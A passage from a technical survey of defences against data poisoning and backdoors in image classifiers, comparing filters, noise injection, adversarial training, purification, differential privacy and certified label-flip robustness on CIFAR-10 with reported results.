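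In a victim network trained on data with 4% poison, Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons spread through feature space like clean images and that none collided with the target. Filters did little better than guessing at which images were poisoned. In the 2021 paper, they plotted another successful attack in which the poisons gathered on the opposite side from the target, and training moved the target into their class. A correctly labelled poison passes the deep k-NN vote if it stays among images of its own class.

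Liu and colleagues tested deep k-NN against gradient matching on 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, with ρ = 1% and pixel changes of up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. After 80 epochs of training from scratch, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases, both with deep k-NN and with no defence. Deep k-NN also had almost no effect on clean accuracy. Peri and colleagues, who proposed deep k-NN, had warned that it might not work if an attack did not cluster its poisons in feature space.

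### EPIC: isolated gradients

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, searched for unusual examples using gradients instead of features. They first tried different subsets of a set of 500 poisons to find the smallest one that still made an attack work. For gradient matching on a network trained from scratch, the smallest subset contained only 8% of the poisons, about 40 images. When the victim retrained only the last layer on Bullseye poisons, it contained about 90%. Their explanation is that few images can come close to a target gradient with millions of components when the attacker may change each pixel only slightly. The gradient of a last layer has far fewer components to match.

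These "effective" poisons did not have unusually high losses, so trimming by loss removed many clean images and still missed the poisons. But a few epochs into training, their gradients differed from those of their own class and from one another. Yang and colleagues attribute this to each poison starting as a different picture before its gradient is moved towards that of an image in another class. The example with 100 axes shows that poisons can have a combined effect even when no two of them have anything in common.

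Their defence, EPIC (Effective Poison Identification), works in four steps:

1. Train on all the data for a warm-up period of 10 to 30 epochs.
2. Within each class, choose a set of representative examples called medoids, usually 10% to 30% of the data. The medoids should minimise the total distance from every example's gradient to that of its nearest medoid.
3. Assign every example to its nearest medoid, and permanently drop any medoid that has no example but itself.
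4. Train on the rest for a few epochs, then return to step 2.

Suppose the gradients of one class are the numbers 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12 and 30. The best three medoids are 1, 11 and 30. The first two each represent three examples, while 30 represents only itself, so EPIC drops it. With four medoids, the best choice also splits one of the groups of three, leaving a clean example by itself, and EPIC drops that too. Using more medoids therefore removes more poison but also more clean data, and every further round removes some more of the clean data.

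Finding the best medoids is NP-hard, so EPIC adds them one at a time, always choosing the one that reduces the total distance most. It replaces full gradients with the gradient of the loss with respect to the last layer's input, which takes little computation and captures most of the variation in gradient size.

Yang and colleagues prove that dropping examples in this way does little harm to ordinary learning. Let r be the largest change that the dropped examples make to the size of the training gradient, G an upper limit on that gradient's size, and η the step size. If ½‖∇L‖² ≥ μL for some constant μ > 0, where L is the training loss, then after t steps

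L(θₜ) ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ · L(θ₀) + r(2G − r) / 2μ

The condition means that the gradient cannot vanish while the loss is still high, so training does not get stuck. The first term of the bound shrinks towards zero, and the second is small when r is small. Yang and colleagues expect the condition to hold after the first few epochs, which is when EPIC starts to drop examples. The theorem is about learning and does not show that the model is secure, because L is the loss on the full dataset, including the poison, and the bound does not guarantee that EPIC removes the right examples.

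The evidence for that is experimental. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with ρ = 1% in the gradient-matching and Bullseye attacks. Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that also matches gradients.

| Attack | What the victim trains | Attack success without EPIC | With EPIC | Clean accuracy without EPIC | With EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | everything, from scratch | 45 | 1 | 95.0 | 90.3 |
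| Sleeper Agent | everything, from scratch | 78.5 | 11.6 | 94.4 | 88.3 |
| Bullseye Polytope | last layer only | 86 | 1 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Feature collision | last layer only | 40 | 0 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| Bullseye Polytope | everything, from a pretrained network | 80 | 0 | 92.2 | 92.4 |

EPIC lowers clean accuracy only when training starts from scratch, because discarding images leaves fewer to learn features from. Using fewer medoids makes the drop smaller. With a tenth of the data as medoids, gradient matching succeeded 2.3% of the time and clean accuracy was 92.5%. When the attacker could change pixels twice as much, 10% of attacks succeeded under the same setting, compared with 90% without a defence.

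### Newer tests disagree

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) retested deep k-NN with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10 and k set to the class size of 5,000. Its results are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Test | Attack | Without defence | With deep k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope | 100 | 75 |
| Han and colleagues | Bullseye Polytope | 100 | 0 |
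| Yang and colleagues | Gradient matching | 25 | 21 |
| Liu and colleagues | Gradient matching | 75 | 75 |
| Han and colleagues | Gradient matching | 95 | 10 |

All of these tests allowed pixel changes of up to 16, except that of Yang and colleagues, which allowed up to 8. Different values of k might explain the gap for Bullseye Polytope, because 500 poisons clustered together can outvote the target's class unless k is above 1,000.

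The gradient-matching result is stranger, since the filter found only 39 of the 500 poisons on average. Those could have been the few that mattered, because only about 40 poisons are estimated to be effective, but the filter barely helped in Yang and colleagues' own test. Clean accuracy also fell from 94.9% to 90.1%, a larger drop than removing about 225 of 50,000 images should cause. The other four defences tested alongside the filter ended between 88% and 91% too, although one of them removed 40% of the data. The defended networks therefore probably trained under different conditions from the undefended ones, and that difference may also have weakened the attack. Until someone separates the filter's effect from that of the training conditions, the result is poor evidence that a neighbour vote stops gradient matching.

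Even against attacks on features, the filter found far less poison than in 2019. Han and colleagues tested it with pixel changes limited to 8, 16 and 22, and it found 34, 85 and 115 of the 500 feature-collision poisons, and 65, 176 and 219 of the Bullseye ones, respectively. This suggests that under a tight limit many poisons stay too close to their own class to lose the vote.

EPIC held gradient matching to between 5% and 10% in the same tests, but at the limit of 16 it discarded 20,174 images, of which only about 60 were poisons. Removing that many images at random would have caught about 200. This makes EPIC a poor tool for identifying poison, though it is consistent with Yang and colleagues' account, in which the ineffective poisons form large groups that EPIC keeps.

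Han and colleagues' own defence, SAGE, replaces class labels in the vote with verdicts on a few inspected examples. Its default set for CIFAR-10 has 22 images: two confirmed clean ones from each class and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, computes the features. For each remaining image x, SAGE then calculates

ĝ(x) = Σ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ)) · gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(x, xⱼ))

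where the sums run over the inspected images xⱼ, sim is the cosine similarity of two feature vectors, gⱼ is 1 for a poison and 0 for a clean image, and τ controls how strongly the closest images dominate. It drops x if the result is at least 0.5. The clean images outnumber the poisons ten to one, so x has to be much more similar to the poisons.

SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons in every targeted attack on CIFAR-10, including gradient matching, and removed fewer than 1,000 images in total. Gradient-matching poisons are evidently detectable in feature space, at least with an outside network and known poisons for comparison, even though they do not lie among images of another class. Clean-label backdoors were harder to defend against, with attack success falling from 91% to 13% on the easiest of four and from 94% to 46% on the hardest.

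Finding the two confirmed poisons is the difficult part. At ρ = 1%, a defender who inspects images at random has to check about 200 to come across two, and must also recognise them as poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this kind.

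## Why does adding noise to training data weaken poison?

Filters can miss poison that stays among images of its own class. Noise injection does not require finding the poison, because it changes every training image slightly.

### Noise as a penalty on steep slopes

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding small random noise to a network's inputs has nearly the same effect as penalising steep slopes in its output. Take a model with one input x, an output F(x) and the squared loss (F(x) − y)². Each time the model trains on an example, add fresh noise u to x, with mean 0 and variance σ². For small u,

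F(x + u) ≈ F + uF′ + ½u²F″

where F′ is the slope of the output at x and F″ its curvature. Subtracting y, squaring, and dropping powers of u above the second gives

(F − y)² + 2u(F − y)F′ + u²[F′² + (F − y)F″]

Over many draws, u averages 0 and u² averages σ², so the average loss is

(F − y)² + σ²F′² + σ²(F − y)F″

The last term is negligible at the minimum because a flexible model with enough data outputs the average y for each x, apart from an error of order σ², so F − y averages almost zero. This leaves the ordinary loss plus the penalty σ²F′². With many inputs, the penalty is σ² times the sum of the squared slopes.

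For the linear model F = θx, the slope is θ and the curvature is zero, so the penalty is exactly σ²θ², as in ridge regression. In the earlier example with four clean points on the line y = 2x, noise with σ = 1 lowers the fitted slope from 2 to 60/34 = 1.76, so noise worsens the fit even on clean data. Noise also doesn't correct a wrong output. With the bad point at x = 10 and y = 0, adding noise lowers the slope from 0.46 to 0.44, slightly further from the true value of 2.

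Bishop derived a similar penalty for cross-entropy. It weights each squared slope of the raw score, which the network turns into a probability p, by p(1 − p). The weight is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.01 at p = 0.99, so the smoothing acts mostly near the decision boundary. A targeted attack has to work there because it bends the boundary around a single image.

### Why a poisoned image is sensitive

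A typical clean-label poison differs from the original image by at most 8 or 16 levels per value, on a scale of 0 to 255. These small changes have a large effect because the attacker coordinates them. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose changing any of them by one level raises or lowers the network's "frog" score by the same amount. If the attacker moves every value in the direction that raises the score, all 3,072 effects add up. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical total is only √3,072 ≈ 55 times the effect of one value. The attacker's change therefore moves the score about 55 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does.

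An ordinary image can therefore tolerate noise as large as the attacker's changes. But by the same arithmetic, noise does not cancel the poison where the network is close to linear, because the coordinated change remains in the noisy image. To help, noise must either train the network to respond less sharply to changes in its input or disrupt some part of the poison that depends on strong curvature.

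Liu and colleagues argue that effective poisons depend on the curvature of the loss. To imitate the gradient of a mislabelled airplane, the attacker has to find a point within a few pixel levels of a frog picture where the gradient is very different from the frog's own, which is possible only where the loss bends sharply. Liu and colleagues plotted the loss around poisoned images and found that each effective poison sat in a small region of high loss. The network's output also varied unusually strongly when they perturbed poisoned images at random. These results are compatible with the finding of Yang and colleagues that effective poisons have unremarkable losses, because a poison's loss can be higher than that of slightly different versions of the same image and still be ordinary for the dataset.

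### Friendly noise

Large random noise also blurs the details that the network needs to recognise the image. Liu and colleagues therefore look for noise that is as large as possible without changing the network's answer. For each image x, they choose the noise u that minimises

KL(p(x + u) ‖ p(x)) − λ‖u‖

with no value of u larger than a fixed limit. Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one such list is from another. The second term rewards large noise, and λ sets its weight. If the network's answer depends on one pixel and hardly at all on another, the minimum puts almost no noise on the former and the maximum on the latter.

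When training from scratch, the full defence works as follows:

1. Train for five epochs with random noise only.
2. Find the friendly noise for every image by gradient descent, and store it.
3. In every later epoch, train on each image plus its stored friendly noise plus fresh random noise.

Step 2 must happen before the poison takes effect, but after the network has learned a rough decision boundary. Until then, the network's outputs don't indicate which pixels matter. The random noise alters the sensitive pixels that friendly noise leaves unchanged, and an attacker cannot predict it.

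The noise can be computed with a different network from the one it protects. Liu and colleagues computed it with AlexNet and LeNet, two older and smaller designs, and used it to train an 18-layer network. No gradient-matching attack succeeded, and clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 points of the original version. Training with the defence took 37 minutes, compared with 48 for EPIC.

### How much the friendly part adds

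Liu and colleagues tested the components alone and in combination against gradient matching, with ρ = 1% and pixel changes of up to 16. Noise had a limit or scale of 32 when used alone, and 16 for each part of a combination. Results are in per cent.

| Noise added in training | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 93.5 |
| Friendly only | 10 | 91.7 |
| Gaussian only | 0 | 89.5 |
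| ±32 at random only | 5 | 89.3 |
| Uniform only | 0 | 91.6 |
| Friendly and Gaussian | 0 | 91.5 |
| Friendly and ±16 at random | 0 | 91.5 |
| Friendly and uniform | 5 | 91.9 |

The combination stopped the attack and kept two more points of accuracy than Gaussian noise alone, but uniform noise alone did just as well. Noise that is always +32 or −32 has a standard deviation of 32, while uniform noise between −32 and 32 has one of only 18.5, so much of the difference in accuracy between the random types may come from their different strengths. Weaker Gaussian noise might have closed the gap too.

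The attack success rates can't distinguish between the methods either. They come from 20 poisoned datasets, so each success adds five percentage points, and zero successes in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The experiment shows that noise of this size defeats gradient matching when training starts from scratch, but it is weak evidence that optimising the noise is worth the effort.

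Backdoors were harder to stop. Friendly noise plus random noise of ±16 cut Sleeper Agent's attack success rate from 83.5% to 21.5%, while friendly plus uniform noise cut it to 34.5%. The stronger noise gave more protection here but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. Against MetaPoison, an attack that simulates several training steps in advance, the success rate fell from 45% to 20%. Some of that improvement may have come from random crops and flips, which only the defended networks used.

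Liu and colleagues designed the defence for poison with small pixel changes. A visible patch of pure black and white pixels stays visible after noise of 16 levels.

### When the feature extractor is fixed

Noise gave much less protection when the victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. In Liu and colleagues' tests, combining friendly noise with random noise lowered the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 100% to 35% and of the feature collision attack from 100% to 30%. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 79%.

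Geiping and colleagues had earlier found that random noise was almost useless. With noise of ±16, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 90% of cases, compared with 100% without a defence. Random noise alone stopped nearly every attack in the table above, but Geiping and colleagues tested it with a fixed feature extractor, against an attack on features, and with half as much noise. Neither team ran random noise alone in both settings, so the results do not show which of these differences matters most.

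The most likely cause is the fixed feature extractor. If noise works by making a network learn gentler slopes, it cannot change slopes learned before noise was added. The coordinated change has already moved the poisoned frog close to the airplane in feature space, and random noise of the same size moves it only a little from there. The final layer then trains on a slightly scattered cluster of points labelled as frogs around the airplane, which is still enough to move the boundary.

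The fall to 79% accuracy is less certain. An extractor trained on clean pictures may produce poor features for noisy ones, but Geiping and colleagues' random noise left accuracy at 90.5%. In *HINT*, Van, Carey and Wu (2023) repeated the friendly-noise tests with a separate set of 4,900 images for retraining. Accuracy was about 89%, within two points of the undefended network. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in three of five trials, and feature collision in two of five.

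### Training on freshly made poison

Random noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose. Geiping and colleagues instead carry out small poisoning attacks during training, so that the network learns to resist them. For each batch, their method does the following:

1. Assign each image at random to a "poison" group, with probability s, or otherwise to a "target" group.
2. Choose a wrong label for the targets, namely the most common label in the poison group.
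3. Alter the pixels of the poison group so that training on it would push the targets towards that wrong label.
4. Train on both groups with their original labels.

When step 3 uses gradient matching, the attack runs for five iterations instead of the usual 250. This can be enough because the defender crafts the poison on the network being trained, whereas a real attacker has to use a substitute. The defender does not need to know the real target, since each batch uses different images as targets.

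With s = 0.75, the success rate of gradient matching against a network trained from scratch fell from 90% to zero. Clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%, and training took 4 hours 14 minutes instead of 16 minutes. Liu and colleagues trained for longer with the same defence and measured a smaller drop in accuracy, from 93.5% to 91.3%.

This method also worked with a fixed extractor, provided that most of each batch was poisoned. The Bullseye Polytope attack succeeded 90% of the time with s = 0.25, 70% with s = 0.5 and 10% with s = 0.75, where clean accuracy was 88.6%. The pretrained network in this test had already been trained with the defence. When Geiping and colleagues retrained only its last layer, using ordinary training on the poisoned data, the attack succeeded just 20% of the time. This supports the idea that protection depends mostly on how the extractor learned its features.

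Plots of the feature space show that poisoned images gather less tightly around the target in a defended network, and that the network assigns the target's class to those that do come close, as if they were ordinary images with a wrong label.

Practising against one attack also protected against others. When the defender used gradient matching in step 3 with a fixed extractor, feature collision succeeded 16% of the time, Bullseye Polytope 5% and a hidden-trigger backdoor 3%. The hidden-trigger attack succeeded 25% of the time when the defender practised against it directly, so imitating the expected attack is not always the best choice.

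### Noise chosen by influence functions

Van and colleagues compute their noise with an influence function rather than drawing it at random. An influence function estimates how a small change to a training example would affect the loss on other data, without retraining the model. Suppose the model is the mean of ten numbers, and a value of 1,000 has pulled it up to 104.5, while trustworthy data average 5.5. Raising any of the ten numbers by 1 raises the mean by 0.1 and increases the loss on the trustworthy data, so lowering them helps.

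For a network, the estimated effect of each pixel of a training example z is

−∇L(V)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ₓ∇f(θ; z)

where L(V) is the average loss on a validation set V. From right to left, the formula gives the effect of a pixel on the example's gradient, the effect of that gradient on the trained parameters, and the effect of those parameters on the validation loss. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Van and colleagues approximate its inverse, because computing it exactly would take too long.

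HINT first ranks the training images by their influence on the validation loss and selects the half with the largest effect, whether good or bad. At three points during training, it changes those images by up to 16 levels in the direction that should lower the validation loss.

The table shows clean accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 when attackers used a mixture of four methods to lower overall accuracy. At ρ = 100%, they had altered every training image.

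| ρ | No defence | HINT | Friendly and random noise | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9 | 93.6 | 89.3 | 87.3 |
| 40% | 91.7 | 92.1 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| 80% | 80.0 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 85.4 |
| 100% | 48.6 | 90.8 | 86.8 | 84.7 |

Up to ρ = 40%, the attack does so little damage that friendly noise and EPIC do more harm than good. Changing images has its clearest advantage over discarding them in the last row, where every image is altered and a filter that found them all would leave nothing to train on. The altered images still show the right objects under the right labels, and both noise methods recover most of what they contain.

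HINT also did well against targeted attacks. It stopped all five gradient-matching attacks, and four out of five for each of MetaPoison, Bullseye Polytope and feature collision. Five trials are very few, though, since a defence that fails 45% of the time has a 5% chance of stopping all five attacks. Unlike random noise, HINT also needs a validation set that the attacker has not touched, for which Van and colleagues used 1,000 images.

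### Random labels against wrong labels

Adding noise to the inputs does not correct wrong labels. Adding noise to the labels can also help, by making it harder for the network to memorise individual examples. The defender randomly changes a few labels at every training step, with new changes each time, so no example keeps the same randomly assigned label for long.

Once a two-class network trained with cross-entropy has memorised an image and gives its label a probability of 0.99, the image's gradient is scaled by only 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. If the label then flips, the gradient reverses direction and is scaled by 0.99, so one step undoes many earlier small ones. Flips disrupt a pattern shared by a thousand images less, because at a flip rate of 10%, about 900 of the labels match the pattern at any step and 100 contradict it.

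Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, turned this into a theorem. In their model, half of each input is a weak signal that reveals the class, and the other half is random noise specific to that example. The input has far more dimensions than there are examples, so a network can fit the training set by memorising the random half. With high probability, a two-layer network trained in the ordinary way does this. Its training loss goes to almost zero, but its error on new data is at least 24%. With label flips, the training loss never gets close to zero, but the error on new data is at most

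2 · exp(−Cd/n²)

where d is the number of dimensions, n the number of examples and C a constant. The flips keep memorisation below a fixed level while the signal continues to grow.

The theorem assumes that all the original labels are correct, so it does not cover fixed label errors. The argument should partly carry over, because a network can learn a scattered wrong label only from details specific to that image. In experiments reported in *Noise against noise*, random label noise reduced the effect of fixed errors, while the usual random noise on the parameters did not. Label noise also improved existing methods that select examples or correct their labels.

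*Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021) leaves the original labels unchanged and adds images that belong to none of the classes, with random labels that keep changing. Fitting these images takes up spare capacity that the network might otherwise use to memorise real labelling errors. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures memorisation directly, by how well an extra output layer can predict random labels, and adds a penalty based on this measure. On ImageNet with 10% wrong labels, a stronger penalty made the network fit fewer of the wrong labels while it continued to fit the correct ones. Test accuracy was highest at a penalty strength where the network fitted correct labels much better than wrong ones.

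Label noise can also do harm. Suppose there are two classes, 30% of the labels are already wrong, and the defender flips another 20% at random. At any step, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38% of the labels are wrong, and the right label's lead over the wrong one shrinks from 40 percentage points to 24. Huang and colleagues' theorem therefore requires a low flip rate, and training needs more steps than an ordinary run takes to fit its data.

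Random flips should also do little against a backdoor or a large group of systematic errors. The network learns these as patterns that many examples share, and the flips average out whether the pattern is true or false.

### Stronger augmentation

Most image networks already train on randomly cropped and mirrored pictures, which is called data augmentation. Stronger versions include mixup, which blends two images and their labels; cutout, which blanks out a square; and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another and adjusts the label in proportion. Geiping and colleagues treat these as special cases of training on freshly made poison. Mixup imitates an attack that overlays a faint copy of the target, and CutMix imitates one that pastes in a patch.

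The experiments used the patch backdoor that deep k-NN had barely affected. CutMix lowered the attack success rate from 70% to 26% for the checkerboard patch and from 80% to 26% for the logo. Clean accuracy fell by at most about half a point, and training took no longer. Pasting in random checkerboards instead gave rates of 30% and 66%, so training with meaningless patches protected mainly against triggers of the same kind. Patches optimised to do the most damage protected even less (63% and 80%), perhaps because the optimisation did not resemble what the attacker had done.

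Augmentation is less effective when the poison covers the whole image. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, strong augmentation lowered Sleeper Agent's success rate only from 83% to 70%. Like gradient matching, Sleeper Agent prepares its poisons under random crops and flips, so those two transformations offer little protection.

### Purifying the images

Purification replaces each image with a cleaned copy before the classifier trains on it. The simplest purifier is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Others use a generative model, a network that has learned what typical images look like. PureGen, for example, moves an image towards typical ones over hundreds of small steps.

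*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) does this in one step. An encoder turns the image into an eight-by-eight grid of vectors and replaces each vector with the closest of 512 stored ones. A decoder then rebuilds the image. Each of the 64 positions takes nine bits, so the image is compressed from 3,072 bytes to 72, which should leave little room for the attacker's exact pixel values. A second network, trained to tell rebuilt images from real ones, pushes the decoder towards sharp results. Without this network, the purifier still stopped the poison, but the images were blurry and the classifier was less accurate.

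The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with ρ = 1%, in per cent. Narcissus is a clean-label backdoor.

| Defence | Gradient matching: attack success | Clean accuracy | Narcissus: attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 94.8 | 44.0 | 94.9 |
| Friendly and random noise | 0 | 91.2 | 8.3 | 91.0 |
| JPEG | 0 | 90.0 | 1.8 | 92.9 |
| PureGen (diffusion) | 0 | 90.9 | 1.6 | 91.0 |
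| PureGen (energy-based) | 1 | 93.0 | 1.4 | 92.9 |
| PureVQ-GAN | 0 | 92.8 | 1.6 | 94.6 |

JPEG stopped the attacks about as well as the generative purifiers did, which suggests that most of the protection comes from losing fine detail. The main advantage of the generative purifiers is that they preserve more accuracy. PureVQ-GAN also cleans test images before classifying them, so its result against Narcissus may be partly due to removing the trigger itself, which noise during training cannot do. Branch and colleagues report that the purified images differ from the originals by only about 2.5 levels on average, but this figure needs checking because that is surprisingly accurate for a 72-byte copy.

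A generative purifier needs training data of its own, which may also be poisoned. Branch and colleagues trained theirs on the same poisoned images as the classifier, relying on the 99% that were clean. Relying on clean images offers less protection against attacks on overall accuracy, which may alter most of the dataset. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) avoids the problem by cleaning the whole training set with a ready-made diffusion model, a type of network trained to remove noise from images. *ECLIPSE* (2024) instead trains a diffusion model on a small number of images. In its experiments, enlarging that set with ordinary augmentation left the purifier ineffective against some attacks, possibly because the model then learns to produce augmented pictures instead of natural ones.

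## What guarantees can randomised training give?

Tests against known attacks do not show whether a new attack would get past the same noise. A certificate is a proof that a result cannot change unless an attacker alters more than a stated number of training examples, so it also covers new attacks within that limit. Researchers obtain certificates mainly by adding so much noise during training that no single example matters much, or by training many models on different data and letting them vote.

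### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Differential privacy comes from work on confidential data. A hospital that publishes a model may want to hide whether any particular patient was in the training set. It can do this if training is random and would have produced much the same models, with much the same probabilities, without that patient. In the definition used by Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, a training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one example, and for any set S of possible models,

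P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, changing one example can raise the probability of any outcome by at most 10.5%. The term δ, typically about 10⁻⁵, allows for rare exceptions.

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) introduced DP-SGD, which modifies stochastic gradient descent as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of N examples and compute the gradient of the loss on each one separately.
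2. Shorten any gradient longer than a limit b to length b, keeping its direction.
3. Average the clipped gradients and add random Gaussian noise Z, whose scale is proportional to b.
4. Take a step of size η as usual, and add the privacy lost in this step to a running total.

*Adversary Instantiation* (2021) writes the update in one line:

θ ← θ − η · [ (1/N) · Σ clip(∇f(θ; sᵢ)) + Z ],  where clip(v) = v · min(1, b/‖v‖)

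Replacing one example in a batch moves the average by at most 2b/N, and the noise hides a change of that size. Many developers already clip gradients for other reasons, but they usually do so after averaging, which does not limit a single example's influence on the average.

Clipping alone helps with the ten numbers from the start of this report, where 1,000 had replaced the 10. At θ = 5.5, the numbers 1 to 5 pull θ down with strengths of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, while 6 to 9 and 1,000 pull it up with strengths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 1,989. If each pull is clipped to at most 5, both sides add up to 19, so θ stays at 5.5, the mean of the original data. Clipping a single parameter's gradient like this is the same as using the Huber loss. The noise then makes θ wander around 5.5.

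### How much can k altered examples change?

Ma and colleagues turned the definition into a bound on poisoning. Let C be any non-negative cost of the trained model, such as its error rate, and J(D) its expected value over the randomness of training on D. Take δ = 0 for now. For any threshold a, the models with a cost above a form a set, so the definition applies to them: altering one example multiplies P(C > a) by at most e^ε. The expected value of a non-negative quantity is the area under the curve of P(C > a) as a runs upwards from zero. If the new curve is nowhere more than e^ε times as high as the old one, its area cannot be more than e^ε times as large either. Altering k examples amounts to k single changes in a row, so

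J(D′) ≤ e^(kε) · J(D)

Swapping D and D′ shows that the cost cannot fall by more than the same factor. This bound matters when the attacker wants a low cost, such as a small distance from a model they have chosen.

Suppose the expected error on clean data is 5% and ε = 0.1. Altering ten training examples can multiply this error by at most e¹ = 2.72, which gives 13.6%. With twenty altered examples, the limit is 36.9%. With thirty, the factor is 20.1 and the limit reaches 100%, so the bound is useless, even though thirty examples are only 0.06% of a training set of 50,000. Halving ε doubles the number of altered examples for the same limit on error, but requires more noise.

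The bound also covers targeted attacks if C is 1 when the model misclassifies the target example and 0 otherwise. If 1% of training runs on clean data produce a model that misclassifies it, altering ten training examples can raise that to at most 2.7%.

DP-SGD has a positive δ, which makes the bound slightly weaker. Each alteration can add up to δ times the largest possible loss, and later alterations multiply that amount too. With ten alterations at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the δ term adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the error bound.

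Ma and colleagues also attacked private training methods, though not DP-SGD. The methods they attacked added noise either to the training objective or to the finished parameters. On a dataset of 1,598 wines, altering 100 of them pushed the predicted quality of a poor wine towards a high score. The attacks grew stronger with k, as the theory predicts, but did less damage than the bound allows. The bound may be loose, since it ignores how a particular method learns, or better attacks may exist. When they weakened the privacy from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.5, their attack came closer to the bound.

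### Why DP-SGD can help beyond its bound

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, used DP-SGD without aiming for meaningful privacy. In some of their tests they clipped gradients but added no noise, so ε was infinite and the bound above guaranteed nothing. They studied how poisoning changes the gradients. When they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses and kept the label "dress", the poisoned gradients were longer than the clean ones and pointed against them. They call any method that reduces these differences gradient shaping.

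Hong and colleagues retrained a network on backdoored data, in which 1% of the images had a white square in the corner and the label "coat". The gradients from the poisoned images were much larger than those from clean images at first, but the gap shrank as the network learned to associate the square with the label. Clipping therefore has to work early in training, while the poisoned gradients are still larger.

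Clipping worked well against a feature-collision attack that added one altered example to the data used to retrain a model. On customer purchase records, it cut the attack success rate from 47% to 9%, and the model lost less than a tenth of its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it cut the success rate from 50% to 21%, and the model lost about 15% of its accuracy in the better setting.

Several poisons can overcome the limit, because five gradients of length b can still add up to a length of 5b. When the attacker could keep adding poisons to the purchase records, clipping left the success rate above 94% but raised the average number of poisons needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Strong noise stopped most of these attacks but also destroyed between 61% and 75% of the models' accuracy. Hong and colleagues point out that the noise stays constant while clean gradients shrink during training. They suggest scaling the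 noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch, which would give up the privacy guarantee.

How well clipping worked against attacks on overall accuracy depended on how similar the poisons were. Hong and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell dresses from coats, with ρ = 29%. With random label flips, clipping reduced the relative loss of accuracy from 2.8% to 1.1%. It did not help against a stronger attack that used 3,970 copies of a single coat image and 350 dress images of two types, and a tight limit increased the loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Limiting each example's influence does little when thousands of examples push the model in exactly the same direction. This attack is unrealistic because a defender could easily remove the duplicates, but it shows that clipping provides no general protection.

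The protection from DP-SGD can persist after a model is retrained without it. When Hong and colleagues trained a model on clean purchase records with DP-SGD and then retrained it on poisoned data in the ordinary way, single-poison attacks succeeded 17% of the time instead of 47%. Geiping and colleagues saw the same pattern with networks pretrained on freshly made poison. DP-SGD needs careful tuning because its performance depends heavily on the clipping limit, noise level, learning rate and batch size, according to the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025).

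### Voting over random labels

Differential privacy limits an average over training runs, but someone refused a loan may want to know whether a few wrong labels could have changed that decision. This is hard to work out for an ordinary classifier. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-complete to find the smallest number of label changes that would allow some linear classifier to give the attacker's answer. In a dataset with thousands of handwritten digits, relabelling two images of "0" as "4" was enough for a third "0" to be classified as a "4".

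Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, make the question easier by changing the classifier. For two classes, their method works as follows:

1. Copy the training set and flip each label at random with probability q.
2. Train a classifier on the copy and record its answer for the test example.
3. Repeat this for many copies and return the majority answer.

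Let p be the winner's share of the vote over all possible random copies. Suppose the attacker flips r of the original labels. For each of these labels, the probabilities q and 1 − q swap places. The KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is (1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q), and because the random flips are independent, the divergence for the whole training set is r times that.

To change the answer, the attacker has to bring the winner's share down from p to one half. The KL divergence between an even vote and a vote split p to 1 − p is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). Training and voting only process the labels, and processing can never increase a KL divergence. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

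r · (1 − 2q) · ln((1 − q)/q) < −½ · ln(4p(1 − p))

With q = 0.3, each flipped label adds 0.34 to the left-hand side. If the winner has 99% of the vote, the right-hand side is 1.61, so the answer withstands four flips. Withstanding 100 flips would require the losing answer to get less than about one vote in 10³⁰, which training a few thousand classifiers cannot establish. The required majority is smaller with more noise. With q = 0.45, 99.6% of the vote is enough for 100 flips, but such a large majority is unlikely when nearly half the labels in every copy are wrong.

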